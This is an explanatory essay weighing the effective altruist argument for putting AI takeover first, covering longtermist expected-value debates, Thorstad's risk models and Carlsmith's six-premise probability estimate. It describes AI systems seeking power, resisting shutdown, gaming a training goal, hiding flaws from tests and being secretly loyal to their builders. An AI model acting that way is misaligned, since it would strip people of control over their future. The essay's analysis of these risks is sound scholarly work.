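# The Effective Altruist Case for Putting AI Takeover First, and What It Is Said to Neglect

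## What effective altruists argue about AI, and what their critics reply

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find how a given amount of money or work can do the most good. The Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord were among those who coined the name in 2011. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *What's Effective Altruism* (2023) says they were inspired partly by Peter Singer, a philosopher who has argued since the 1970s that people are obliged to help those in extreme poverty. The movement's early institutions grew out of that concern. GiveWell, which Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld started in 2007, looks for the charities that achieve the most per dollar. 80,000 Hours, which MacAskill and Benjamin Todd launched in 2011, advises people on careers that help others. Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell and the foundation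 of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, became independent in 2017, and changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It says it has directed more than $4 billion to good causes since 2014 (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

The reasoning that later led to AI is easiest to see in health. Todd writes in *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem* that British and American public bodies will spend over $1 million to save a life, while GiveWell has found charities that can save a child for about $3,000. If gaps that wide exist, the choice of problem may matter more than how hard anyone works on it, and some other problem might offer an even wider gap. Todd and his colleagues looked for one, considering factory farming, then future generations, then pandemics and AI. They asked whether each problem was large, solvable and neglected by others.

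The worry about AI is older than effective altruism. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000, at first to speed up the arrival of machines more capable than humans, but in 2005 the institute shifted its focus to the dangers of such machines. Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford also worked on these dangers, and his book *Superintelligence* (2014) made them better known. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, date the shift of power towards effective altruists to 2015 and 2016, when people who were less pessimistic than Yudkowsky about making AI safe, and more willing to work with AI companies, became prominent. Open Philanthropy started its AI risk programme in 2016 and quickly became the field's main funder.

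In the same year, 80,000 Hours put AI at the top of its list of problems. Todd says this was because a neural network had mastered the board game Go much faster than expected and many researchers were beginning to predict human-level AI within their lifetimes. According to *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*, the organisation's baseline assumptions made AI risk over a thousand times more promising than health in developing countries, though it also gave readers a quiz that let them vary those assumptions. AI has stayed at or near the top ever since, and in 2025 the organisation stopped investigating problems unrelated to AI.

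### The terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's potential, such as an unending tyranny. Tyranny counts because of lock-in, the literature's term for an event after which some feature of the world lasts for a very long time and is very hard to change.

In an AI takeover, AI systems pursuing their own goals gain control over humanity's future against human wishes. Many writers say "loss of control" instead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) applies that phrase to scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It focuses on the active form, in which the systems themselves undermine human control, and sets aside a passive form, in which people lose control by relying on AI for too many decisions. "Takeover" here means the active form.

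Alignment is the work of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers or users intend, and a misaligned system pursues other goals. AI safety is the wider field that works to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, and it includes evaluation, security and governance as well as alignment. Power concentration here means a small group of people using AI to gain vast, unchecked power over everyone else.

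AI takeover, human extinction and existential catastrophe coincide less often than casual usage suggests. A takeover need not kill everyone. In a comment under the 2026 forum post *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human…*, MacAskill puts the chance that the human species survives past 2100, given that AI has disempowered it, above 50% and perhaps at 80% or more. Another commenter thinks there are compelling arguments that extinction is the most likely result. A permanent human dictatorship would also be an existential catastrophe, even if no AI system had disobeyed anybody and the dictator's systems were perfectly aligned with him.

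### The argument in seven steps

The case for putting takeover first can be laid out like this:

1. **Advanced AI could take over.** 80,000 Hours' *Loss of control* gives the usual mechanism. Companies want systems that can carry out long plans, because such systems would be very valuable. Developers train these systems instead of programming them line by line, and so cannot reliably choose the goals that result: one AI, trained to win a simple video game race, learned to chase a coin that had always lain along the route. Almost any long-term goal is easier to reach for a system that stays switched on, keeps its goals intact and gains resources. A capable enough system, or millions of copies of one, might therefore have both a reason to disempower humanity and the means to do it.
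2. **The chance is not negligible.** Profit and competition may lead people to build such systems without enough safeguards, even if they know the danger. Estimates vary enormously. Hilton, who wrote an earlier version of the 80,000 Hours guide, guessed at around 10% over a century for existential catastrophe from AI of any kind.
3. **The loss would be immense.** It would fall on everyone alive and, for those who give weight to future generations, on everyone who might have lived well afterwards.
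4. **Work can lower the chance.** Technical research might yield systems that people can trust or at least contain, and policy might stop companies from deploying the ones they cannot.
5. **Too little work is being done.** Hilton counted around 300 people working directly on the problem. A more recent figure, from 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*, is about 1,000 on alignment and control.
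6. **So large resources should go to reducing the danger.**
7. **Those resources should go to alignment in particular**, ahead of the other problems that AI creates.

The argument relies on expected value, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over all outcomes. Cutting the chance that eight billion people die by a tenth of a percentage point saves eight million lives in expectation, not counting future generations. The argument can therefore hold even if the probability in step 2 is low, but it fails if step 4 is wrong, because work that changes nothing has no value however much is at stake. Step 5 matters because of diminishing returns. The first people to work on a problem take the best opportunities, and each later arrival tends to add less.

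Steps 1 to 5 closely match the argument 80,000 Hours publishes, which has five claims and ends with "neglected and tractable". Step 7 has been more a habit of emphasis than a stated premise, as 80,000 Hours has more or less said. It ranked "risks from artificial intelligence" first from 2016, but *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) acknowledges that the organization's guide to those risks dealt mainly with AI whose goals conflict with human interests. A reader could easily come away thinking that "AI is the most important problem" and "alignment is the most important problem" were the same claim. Given steps 1 to 6, the second follows from the first only if takeover is by far the worst thing AI might bring about, or by far the easiest to prevent.

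### The critique

Critics complain that focusing on AI takeover sidelines the harms people do to one another with AI. Companies and governments may use it to gather power, its profits may go to a few owners, and it may take away most people's livelihoods. These critics argue that money and political attention spent on a hypothetical machine revolt are then unavailable for those problems. BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024) asks effective altruists to ensure that people living now can lead minimally good lives and to address global asymmetries in wealth and power. It also complains that catastrophising about the future steers investors towards philosophers who study AI's existential threats. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) is milder. The organisation takes long-term risks seriously but objects to the "outsized attention" that superintelligence receives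 while highly capable models already need governing.

Some critics also reject steps 1 and 2. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that some experts think AI will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. But the complaint about neglect doesn't depend on rejecting those steps, since AlgorithmWatch can accept that a takeover is possible and still object to steps 5, 6 and 7.

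At steps 5 and 6, the two sides are partly addressing different questions. Effective altruists are making a claim about where the next person or dollar should go, given what everyone else is already doing. 80,000 Hours says the world "wouldn't function if everyone tried to work on preventing AI takeover", and that its list would have to change completely if everyone took its advice. Someone could accept this and still believe that society as a whole should spend far more on unemployment than on takeover. Critics can fairly reply that the claim stays modest only while the people making it have little influence. Once ministers and company boards listen to a movement, its ranking starts to shape what everyone else does, and a legislature's time is harder to divide than a research budget. Whether attention to takeover has actually crowded anything out is an empirical question.

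Step 7 is the weakest step, and some of the sharpest criticism of it comes from people who care about takeover. Adam Jones argues in *Alignment is not all you need* that a problem of power distribution would remain even if researchers solved the alignment problem. MacAskill goes further in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025). (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can learn to do roughly the range of tasks a human can.) He thinks the other problems raised by AGI are, taken together, at least as big a deal as technical alignment and engineered pandemics. In his 2026 comment, he guessed that AI safety still gets ten to a hundred times more money and labour from the movement than extreme power concentration does. 80,000 Hours has moved the same way. In June 2025 it placed AI-enabled power grabs near the top of its list and wrote that, because so few people work on them,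 they might be even more important to work on than takeover, though they could turn out to be less pressing than they look.

Effective altruists' own test of neglectedness now counts in favour of the critics' concern about dictators, which has gained considerable support within the movement. The test has done much less for the critics' other concerns, and the worry about clerical workers has gained rather little support. MacAskill's illustrative list of sixteen causes includes human coups and the preservation of democracy but not wages, unemployment or the ownership of AI's profits, though he separately suggests working out how the AI transition could benefit the global poor. Todd treats job loss mainly as something for readers to plan their careers around, and expects wilder consequences well before mass unemployment becomes a serious risk.

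### Why "near-term" is a poor label

People often describe this dispute as one between near-term and long-term concerns. Campos and Schiff report a version of this "so-called" division, with "AI ethics" on the short-term side and "AI safety" on the long-term side. The labels fitted better when human-level AI seemed half a century away. Todd notes that the median estimate of the time left until AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus has fallen from 50 years to five since 2020. 80,000 Hours thinks AGI could arrive by 2030. If it does, the organisation thinks the threat to people alive today might plausibly keep AI among the top problems even for someone who gives future generations no weight.

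Several of the supposedly near-term concerns are also still in the future. The power grabs that worry 80,000 Hours involve, for instance, AI systems that are deployed throughout an economy and an army but are secretly loyal to whoever built them. Nobody has yet taken over a country that way. If it happens at all, it may well happen in the same few years as an AI takeover would, and with the same generation of AI. The two dangers differ in whether people or AI systems end up in charge. Timing does very little to show which is worse or which should get additional funding.

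The term "near-term" also causes confusion inside the movement, where it usually refers to work on poverty and animal welfare. When Pedersen and Moss published *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, a reader asked why anyone would classify AI risk as part of longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, when so many members expect trouble within ten years. The reply was that respondents who rated AI highly also gave almost twice as large a share of resources to longtermist causes. The two views therefore tend to go together in practice, though step 3 doesn't strictly require longtermism.

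### Who accepts the argument

Many effective altruists do not accept every step of this argument. Among the roughly 1,850 people who rated causes in that survey, AI risk and global health tied for first place, although more people called AI a top priority (35%) than global health (30%). Asked to divide the movement's resources, respondents gave about 37% to near-term causes that help humans, 35% to longtermist causes and 24% to animals. Those who described themselves as highly engaged leaned more towards AI, giving 39% to longtermist causes, compared with 30% among the rest.

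Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, complains that the public now judges the movement by its loudest minority, the people who put the chance that AI wipes out humanity above 50%, even though the movement also pays for bednets and gets lead out of paint. Her description is fair, but step 2 doesn't require an estimate that high, and someone who says 5% can accept every step. Someone who says 90% may still reject step 4 because they think the work is hopeless.

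80,000 Hours lists the assumptions behind its ranking: that AGI will be transformative and may come soon, that existential risks deserve special weight because of their scale, that future generations matter, and that it is reasonable to back work whose effect is very uncertain. It says that without these assumptions, factory farming and global health would rank higher, and that global health might come first for a reader who also gives no moral weight to animals.

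## Why the loss of humanity's future is given so much weight

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit asked his readers to compare a war that kills 99% of humanity with a war that kills everyone. He thought the second was many times worse, because the survivors of the first could rebuild, and their descendants might live on for millions of years. Most people would probably call the second war only somewhat worse, but step 3 of the argument, that the loss would be immense, reflects Parfit's view.

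### Bostrom's calculation

Nick Bostrom put numbers on this in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He began with a future he considered conservative, in which one billion people live on Earth for another billion years and nobody settles space or creates digital minds. That makes 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. Now suppose someone lowers the chance of losing all this by one millionth of one percentage point. A millionth is 10⁻⁶ and a percentage point is 10⁻², so the cut is 10⁻⁸, and

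10¹⁶ lives × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives.

That is a hundred million lives, in expectation, for a change in probability far too small for anyone to measure.

The multiplication is correct, but the philosopher David Thorstad, the most persistent academic critic of these sums, objects to what the 10⁻⁸ refers to. Thorstad (2023) points out in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that all 10¹⁶ lives will be lived only if humanity survives ten million centuries in a row. Bostrom's cut therefore has to be a cut in the total risk over the whole billion years. To have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting that long at a steady level of risk, humanity would have to keep the risk below about two in a million per century. (Thorstad writes 1.6 in a million, though his formula gives 1.8.) Many people who worry about extinction put this century's risk at 15 to 20%, roughly a hundred thousand times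 higher. The seemingly tiny cut may therefore be enormous, and most of it would have to happen in centuries that nobody alive today can do much about.

### Strong longtermism

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, defend a more general claim. Strong longtermism goes further than ordinary longtermism by holding that the most important feature of what we do today is its effect on the far future, meaning anything more than about a century away. Their precise thesis covers only the most important decisions, such as how a society spends its money or which career a graduate picks. In those decisions, they argue, any option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good in the far future than in the near future.

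The argument depends on the future being very large in expectation. If humanity stays on Earth for a million years with ten billion lives per century, there will be 10¹⁴ lives. Settling the solar system raises the figure to 10²⁷, and filling the Milky Way with digital minds raises it to 10⁴⁵. In an expected value, the largest scenario that anyone takes at all seriously outweighs the rest. For example, a 0.01% credence that biological humans will fill the Milky Way adds 10³² expected lives. Greaves and MacAskill use 10²⁴ as their main estimate and rerun the argument with 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴ for readers who doubt that humanity will settle space. Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁶ falls between the two lower figures.

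The argument also depends on future lives counting as much as present ones. *The moral case for long-term thinking* (MacAskill, Greaves and Thornley, 2021) states this premise as the claim that the moral importance of what happens does not depend on when it happens. If welfare lost 1% of its weight with every year of delay, a life a thousand years from now would count about 1/23,000 as much as a life today, and Greaves and MacAskill concede that even a modest discount would defeat their argument. Nearly all moral philosophers reject such a discount. Economists are more divided. In a survey of specialists that Greaves and MacAskill cite, 38% rejected one.

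Finally, people alive now must be able to change how the far future goes. Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1% chance this century of an AI catastrophe as bad as extinction, and that a billion dollars of careful spending would remove 1% of that risk. That spending would then have a one in 100,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe. On those figures, AI work does more good than the best near-term charity even if only 10¹⁴ lives lie ahead, whereas pandemic preparedness and further asteroid detection do not. So if the future is fairly small, their conclusion depends on AI, the case with the least certain estimates and one for which they say no hard quantitative evidence exists.

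The argument so far concerns only which outcomes are better, and an act with the best outcome can still be wrong, or be more than morality requires. Greaves and MacAskill get from better outcomes to obligation by arguing that people ought to choose something close to the best option when the stakes are very high, the choice violates no serious moral constraint and the personal sacrifice is comparatively small. In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen calls a principle of this sort the Stakes Principle and thinks there are strong grounds to reject it. Someone who agrees with him could accept every number above and still feel free to work on something else.

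### Counting only people now alive

Many people who work on AI risk don't rely on arguments about humanity's long-term future. In *What's long-term about "longtermism"?* (Slow Boring, 2022), the journalist Matthew Yglesias argued that the name is misleading. Those who worry about AI say that current research has a significant chance of causing human extinction within 20 to 40 years. Yglesias considers that factual claim very controversial, but thinks it becomes no more controversial if one adds that we should try hard to prevent the extinction. He imagines someone on a bed net programme who discovers a malaria parasite likely to wipe out humanity within our lifetimes. That person would have to convince others that the parasite was real, but they wouldn't need to share the outlook that led to the discovery.

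In *Simplify EA Pitches to “Holy Shit, X-Risk”*, Nanda (2022) makes the same case from inside the field. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk.) Nanda had recently joined the AI company Anthropic and worked full-time on AI safety, yet he was highly sceptical of total utilitarianism, the view that value is the sum of everyone's welfare, and did not really consider himself a longtermist. He thought a 1% chance that AI causes human extinction within his lifetime was enough to justify the work, and he estimated the chance at 10 to 20%. With eight billion people alive, even a 1% chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths.

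Counting only people alive today makes the argument much easier to accept, but it lowers the stake from 10¹⁶ lives to 8 × 10⁹. Bostrom's cut in risk of a millionth of a percentage point then saves an expected 80 people instead of a hundred million. That is still worth doing if it is cheap. But to put AI takeover first, someone who counts only the living needs a fairly high risk and a real ability to lower it, while a strong longtermist needs very little of either.

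It also leaves open whether AI should come first. Yglesias reports that Eli Lifland, who stress-tested the argument, concluded that existential risk takes priority only if one counts future people. Yglesias replies that prioritising is "a little bit fake" here, because a typical person soon runs out of useful things to do about AI and can give to global health as well. That may be true of an individual, but a foundation with billions to spend has to choose. Nanda grants that a reasonable person could accept his 1% and still think factory farming or global poverty is the bigger problem.

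### Thorstad's constant-risk model

Thorstad's best-known objection concedes nearly everything to the longtermist, including total utilitarianism and expected value, and then asks what follows if the danger is as great as longtermists say. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* (2023) starts from a model that he takes from Toby Ord. Let r be the chance of extinction in any given century and v the value of a century that humanity survives. Humanity enjoys the first century's value only if it gets through one century, the second's only if it gets through two, and so on, so the expected value of the future is

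V = v(1−r) + v(1−r)² + v(1−r)³ + …

There is a short way to add this up. With probability 1−r humanity survives the century, gains v, and then faces exactly the same prospects again. So V = (1−r)(v + V), which rearranges to

V = v(1−r)/r.

At a risk of 20% per century the whole future is worth four centuries. At 0.1% it is worth 999.

Now suppose someone removes all of this century's risk and leaves the risk in later centuries unchanged. Survival this century becomes certain, so the value of the future rises from V to v + V. The gain is v, the value of one century, whatever r is. If r is high, there is more risk to remove but less future to expect beyond it, and the two effects cancel. An action that removes only a fraction f of this century's risk gains fv.

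If a century contains ten billion lives, v is of the same order as the number of people now alive. On this model, counting the whole future therefore gives roughly the same stake that Nanda gets by counting people alive today, without Bostrom's extra factor of a million. Thorstad gives the example of an action that cuts this century's risk by one trillionth. The action is worth a trillionth of a century of human life, and lifting several people out of poverty may well be worth more.

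He considers some ways to repair the longtermist argument. Later centuries might be better or more populous than ours. If value grows with the square of time, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 50,000 centuries like the present one when the risk per century is 0.2%, but only 4.5 when it is 20%. Or the action might lower the risk in every future century, though that would be very hard for any institution founded today to achieve. At 20% risk, a permanent cut of a tenth still gains only five-ninths of a century's value. In both cases high risk reduces the value of acting, which is a problem for anyone who cites high risk as the reason to act.

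### The time of perils

Assuming the time of perils hypothesis, often traced to the astronomer Carl Sagan, does restore astronomical value. Under this hypothesis, risk is high now because humanity has acquired dangerous technology before learning to manage it, but risk will fall to a very low level if humanity gets through the next few centuries. Surviving this century then gives humanity a chance at a very long safe period.

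Suppose the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century after that. The safe period is then worth 999 centuries. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth raises the chance of surviving the century by two percentage points. Humanity then has an 80% chance of surviving the next, so the cut is worth about 16 centuries (0.02 × 0.8 × 999). The table gives the value of the same action, in centuries, under other assumptions from *High risk, low reward*.

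| Risk per century once the perils end | Perils last 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

For the argument to work, the perilous period has to be short and the safety afterwards has to be extreme. Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting either. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but they say little about how that would cut the risk a thousandfold. If wisdom means, for instance, acting as one people instead of as rival nations, Thorstad estimates that the largest countries would care about the danger at most twenty times more than they do now. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, richer societies spend more and more on safety until the risk dwindles away. Thorstad thinks this is among the best arguments available, but objects that the danger in the model comes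 from consumption, whereas the technologies people fear most are AI and engineered diseases. He also objects that societies in the model allocate their resources optimally.

The most important argument here is that advanced AI might itself end the perils, for example by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage every other danger. Thorstad mentions this only in a footnote, setting it aside as too large a subject for one paper. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to him on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that asteroids and nuclear war threaten humanity for as long as they are around, whereas the arrival of superintelligent AI may be a danger that humanity passes through once. A benign superintelligence might then neutralise the other threats. The post puts the chance that something or other secures humanity's long-term survival at 5 or 10%, which its author admits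 is a subjective judgement.

The fact that AI is a one-off danger does little by itself to strengthen the argument. If AI has a 10% chance of ending humanity's future this century and poses no threat afterwards, while all other dangers continue at a constant rate, then removing the AI danger is worth a tenth of the remaining future. That is 100 centuries if the other dangers amount to 0.1% per century, but less than half a century if they amount to 20%. The reply therefore depends mostly on its second half, in which AI suppresses the other dangers. Relying on this is uncomfortable, because an authority strong enough to prevent every catastrophe for a million years would be very hard to remove if it turned out not to be benign.

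Chappell (2025), in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, argues that none of this has to be very probable. Even if we are 99% confident in a model that implies low stakes, the expected stakes are still high if the remaining 1% goes to a model in which they are enormous. An example supports this. Suppose two perilous centuries are followed by a risk of one in ten million per century, low enough for humanity to last about a billion years on average. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth would then be worth some 160,000 centuries, compared with 0.1 in the constant-risk model. The expected value would fall to 0.1 only if we gave this scenario a probability of about one in 1.6 million.

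Thorstad answered in *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), on his blog Reflective Altruism, that probabilities this low are ordinary for claims this strong. The risk has to be startlingly high today, fall by a factor of ten or a hundred thousand within a few centuries, and stay down for perhaps a billion years without exception. He finds it far from obvious that all three together deserve a probability of 1%, or even 10⁻¹⁵. He adds that naming a high-stakes possibility, such as a dictator called Carol who tortures all living beings for a very long time, is no evidence for it. Chappell replied that people reasonably start from different priors, and that Thorstad can't treat his own as the default.

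Chappell has the stronger argument if we consider only the time of perils. Putting the hypothesis's probability below one in a million requires great confidence about technology centuries from now, whereas Thorstad's paper made the much weaker claim that the arguments for the hypothesis are inconclusive. But Thorstad makes a good point that a longtermist who answers doubts about the time of perils, the size of the future and the right theory of decision with "it only needs a small probability" each time has to multiply those small probabilities together.

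The risk must also fall faster than about 1/N in the Nth century for the expected future to be vast, if each century is worth the same. A commenter under Chappell's post correctly noted that with a risk of about 1/N, humanity's expected lifespan would have no upper limit. But it grows so slowly that the first ten million centuries contribute only about 16 centuries to it.

### Whether anyone can steer the far future

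Even a large and safe future gives no reason to act if nobody can tell which actions improve it. Most effects fade. A reform may be repealed within decades, and after a thousand years it is hard to say what difference it made. Greaves and MacAskill accept this for many decisions but look for exceptions in what they call persistent states, conditions that last for an extremely long time once the world enters them. Extinction is the clearest case, since humanity would almost certainly not evolve again. They think rule by a superintelligent AI could be another, because software can copy itself and doesn't age. *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* expresses doubt that anyone can predictably influence anything so far ahead, though it allows that AI may make some effects last longer, for example by keeping a dictator alive.

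Cluelessness is the further worry that we can't tell, even in expectation, whether an action helps. Any trivial act, such as going shopping on a particular day, will change who meets whom and eventually who is born, with huge consequences for good or ill. Greaves and MacAskill answer that such effects are as likely to be good as bad and so cancel out, whereas research meant to make AI safer is more likely to succeed than to backfire. That seems right about shopping, but the claim about AI research is an assumption, and people in the field disagree over which projects help.

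Greaves and MacAskill also discuss a harder version, imagining longtermists in the Middle Ages who would not have thought of hastening the scientific revolution and might have spread Christianity by force instead. Perhaps we are missing something just as important. Greaves and MacAskill reply that one can set aside some probability for "all the other possibilities I haven't thought of" and still choose rationally among the options one knows. On this view, the medieval longtermists could have been rational and still have harmed the people they converted.

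The probabilities are also disputed. Greaves and MacAskill show that their case for AI work would fail if there were 10¹⁴ future lives, the chance of catastrophe were 0.001%, and a billion dollars removed only 0.001% of that chance. They call this combination unreasonable but acknowledge that others disagree. Some philosophers would respond that no single set of numbers is justified, and that a rational person should hold a range of them. If an action looks better than doing nothing on some numbers in the range and worse on others, that person can't rank the two.

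Chappell thinks cluelessness should not affect the decision. If you give some credence to views on which the far effects are unknowable, and some to views on which sensible things like avoiding nuclear war tend to turn out well, he thinks the second set of views should decide what you do. Anthony DiGiovanni objected in the comments that this works only if cluelessness amounts to an expected value of zero. When two options can't be ranked, making one of them slightly better usually leaves them unranked. If he is right, a small reason for optimism is not enough to choose between them. Cluelessness is a much weaker objection to the present-generation version of the argument, because anyone who expects AI to kill people within decades does not need to forecast the far future.

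### Tiny probabilities of enormous gains

Expected value also has an odd consequence that philosophers call fanaticism. A gamble with a minute chance of success beats any amount of certain good if the prize is big enough. Reflective Altruism quotes a blogger, Bentham's Bulldog, who gives a 0.01% chance to Bostrom's much larger figure of 10⁵² future people and calculates that lowering the risk by one part in 10²⁰ would create 10²⁸ lives in expectation. If that reasoning is sound, no amount of certain good done for people alive today could outweigh that tiny reduction in risk.

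Some thinkers would therefore ignore probabilities below a threshold. The Marquis de Condorcet suggested about 10⁻⁵, the mathematician Émile Borel 10⁻⁶, and the philosopher Bradley Monton 5 × 10⁻¹⁶. Greaves and MacAskill reply that nobody calls it fanatical to wear a helmet on a 35-mile bicycle ride, which carries about a one in a million risk of death, while their billion dollars has a one in 100,000 chance of averting catastrophe. This is a good answer for a society but a weaker one for an individual, because on the same assumptions a $10,000 donation has a one in ten billion chance, far below Borel's threshold though well above Monton's. These are also only the chances of averting the catastrophe. The chance that a vast future then follows is smaller, since it must be multiplied by the probability that the time of perils and the other assumptions hold.

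Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening can mostly ignore this debate when judging the danger itself. Nanda points out that people already expect bridges and planes to fail far less often than one time in a thousand, without needing a theory of expected value. But the size of the risk doesn't determine how likely any particular project is to reduce it.

### People who will never exist

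Bostrom's sum counts a life that never begins as a loss, which many people dispute. On person-affecting views, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody. Extinction is terrible for the people it kills, but on these views it deprives the 10¹⁶ people who never come into existence of nothing. If they are left out, the loss in step 3 is reduced to the deaths of people now living and the ruin of what they care about.

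Greaves and MacAskill accept that the case for preventing extinction may depend on rejecting such views, but they argue that AI is different. A misaligned superintelligence might spread through space and create an enormous population of digital workers, and a human tyrant might want many subjects. In those cases, a large population would exist whatever we chose, and our choice would affect how well it lived. Improving the lives of people who will exist anyway is good on nearly every view.

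This answer covers only takeovers in which human beings survive in large numbers, or in which the AI population can feel and counts morally. If a takeover kills everyone and leaves unfeeling machines behind, there is nobody whose life we could have made better, and the person-affecting objection applies in full. Another difficulty is the non-identity problem. What we do now will change which individuals are born, so the people living in a bad future could not say that we had made them worse off, since otherwise they would not exist. Greaves and MacAskill dismiss views on which two futures cannot be compared merely because they contain different people. Mogensen thinks the problem may still block the move from "this future would be better" to "we ought to bring it about".

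### Survival multiplied by quality

Once the quality of the future matters as well as its existence, survival may not be the main thing to work on. MacAskill argues this in Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), the first in a series of essays from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He treats the expected value of the future as a product:

value = chance of survival × quality of the future if we survive.

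"Survival" here means avoiding anything that soon locks in a future of almost no value, including extinction and a permanent AI takeover. Quality runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best future humanity could feasibly reach.

If the chance of survival is 90% and the quality of the future is 10%, the future is worth 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Making survival certain raises this to 0.10, a gain of 0.01. Doubling the quality to 20% raises it to 0.18, a gain of 0.09, which is nine times as much. In MacAskill's own example, survival is 80% and quality is 10%, so eliminating every threat to survival does as much good as raising quality from 10% to 12.5%. Whichever factor is lower has more room for improvement, so even a pessimist who puts survival at 50% and quality at 10% would find more to gain from improving quality.

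The argument depends heavily on that 10%, which is strange to estimate because it is measured against the best feasible future. That future might be so good that a world without poverty, disease or war would score close to zero by comparison. Someone who thinks such a world would achieve most of the possible value should put quality much higher than 10%, which makes survival matter more. MacAskill also considers it less clear that anyone can improve the quality of the far future, and calls this the strongest argument against his view. He therefore claims only that work on survival and work on quality are roughly comparable in value.

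Even so, the formula changes what follows from step 3. A vast future is a reason to prevent an AI takeover, and equally a reason to care who holds power afterwards and what values guide them. MacAskill's suggestions for raising quality include preventing power concentration, giving AI systems good values as well as making them correctable, and deciding carefully how to govern space and what rights digital beings should have.

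## How likely an AI takeover is

Nothing like an AI takeover has ever happened, so anyone estimating its probability has to combine judgements about smaller questions. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) splits the worry into six premises and gives each a probability. He was a researcher at Open Philanthropy, and 80,000 Hours bases much of its case on his report.

### Carlsmith's six premises

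The premises concern AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as science, hacking or military strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans. Each probability is conditional on the premises above it being true, and all six premises are about what happens by 2070.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
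|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will, but that look attractive enough to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, causing over $1 trillion of damage between them | 65% | 14% |
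| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith was torn over the third premise, which is about alignment. He expected a fully aligned system to be very difficult to build because developers can't reliably choose a system's goals. But a system only has to behave well in the situations it actually meets, and he expected ordinary testing to expose many problems unless the system was hiding them.

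He doubted the fourth and fifth premises mostly because he thought people might react in time. He expected smaller failures to come first and serve as warnings. Even a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, would be far less severe than humanity losing control for good. By then governments might have recalled products, passed laws or banned whole classes of system, much as nuclear accidents led some countries to cut back on nuclear power. He gave the sixth premise the highest probability and admitted he hadn't thought about it very much.

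The estimate is a product of probabilities, so doubling the probability of any one premise doubles the result. Raising only the third premise to 80% gives about 10%, while lowering only the fifth to 10% gives 1.3%. AI companies now sell agents that plan and carry out long tasks, so a reader in 2026 may well treat the first two premises as settled. The other four then give 9.9%, even if the reader's view of alignment hasn't changed. Carlsmith's own low and high figures gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and he reported that his central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood. In May 2022 he raised it to above 10%.

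### What multiplying can get wrong

It is correct to calculate the chance that all six premises are true by multiplying the chance of the first by the chance of the second given the first, and so on. But people find it hard to imagine properly that the earlier premises have come true, so they treat the premises as more independent than they are.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and premises 3, 4 and 5 each have a 70% chance of being true if it is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy. Someone who considers the premises one at a time will give each the average, 40%, and multiply to get 6.4%. But the premises tend to be true together, so the correct answer is half of 0.7³ plus half of 0.1³, or about 17%.

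Splitting an argument into more premises also tends to lower the final probability, because most people hesitate to call anything 98% likely. Carlsmith tried compressing his argument into three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is a fairly weak check, since he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six.

A takeover could also happen even if some of the six premises were false. Someone might deploy a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of scientific curiosity without a strong incentive. Carlsmith therefore called his figure a lower bound and would have added a percentage point or two for such cases. He deliberately left out catastrophes in which the wrong people gain power through AI.

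All of these problems make the product too low. Carlsmith's more general doubts are reasons to think it is too high. Stories this specific about the future usually turn out wrong, often for reasons that nobody discussing them had considered. And most of the people he talked to about AI risk were already worried about it.

### Instrumental convergence

Premises 3 and 4 depend heavily on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals. Instrumental convergence is also the mechanism behind step 1. An AI system that runs a company, for instance, will do better over the years if it stays switched on and has more money and computing power. 80,000 Hours points out that the system doesn't need goals in a deep psychological sense, as long as it behaves as if it had them by planning for an outcome and adapting when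 something gets in the way.

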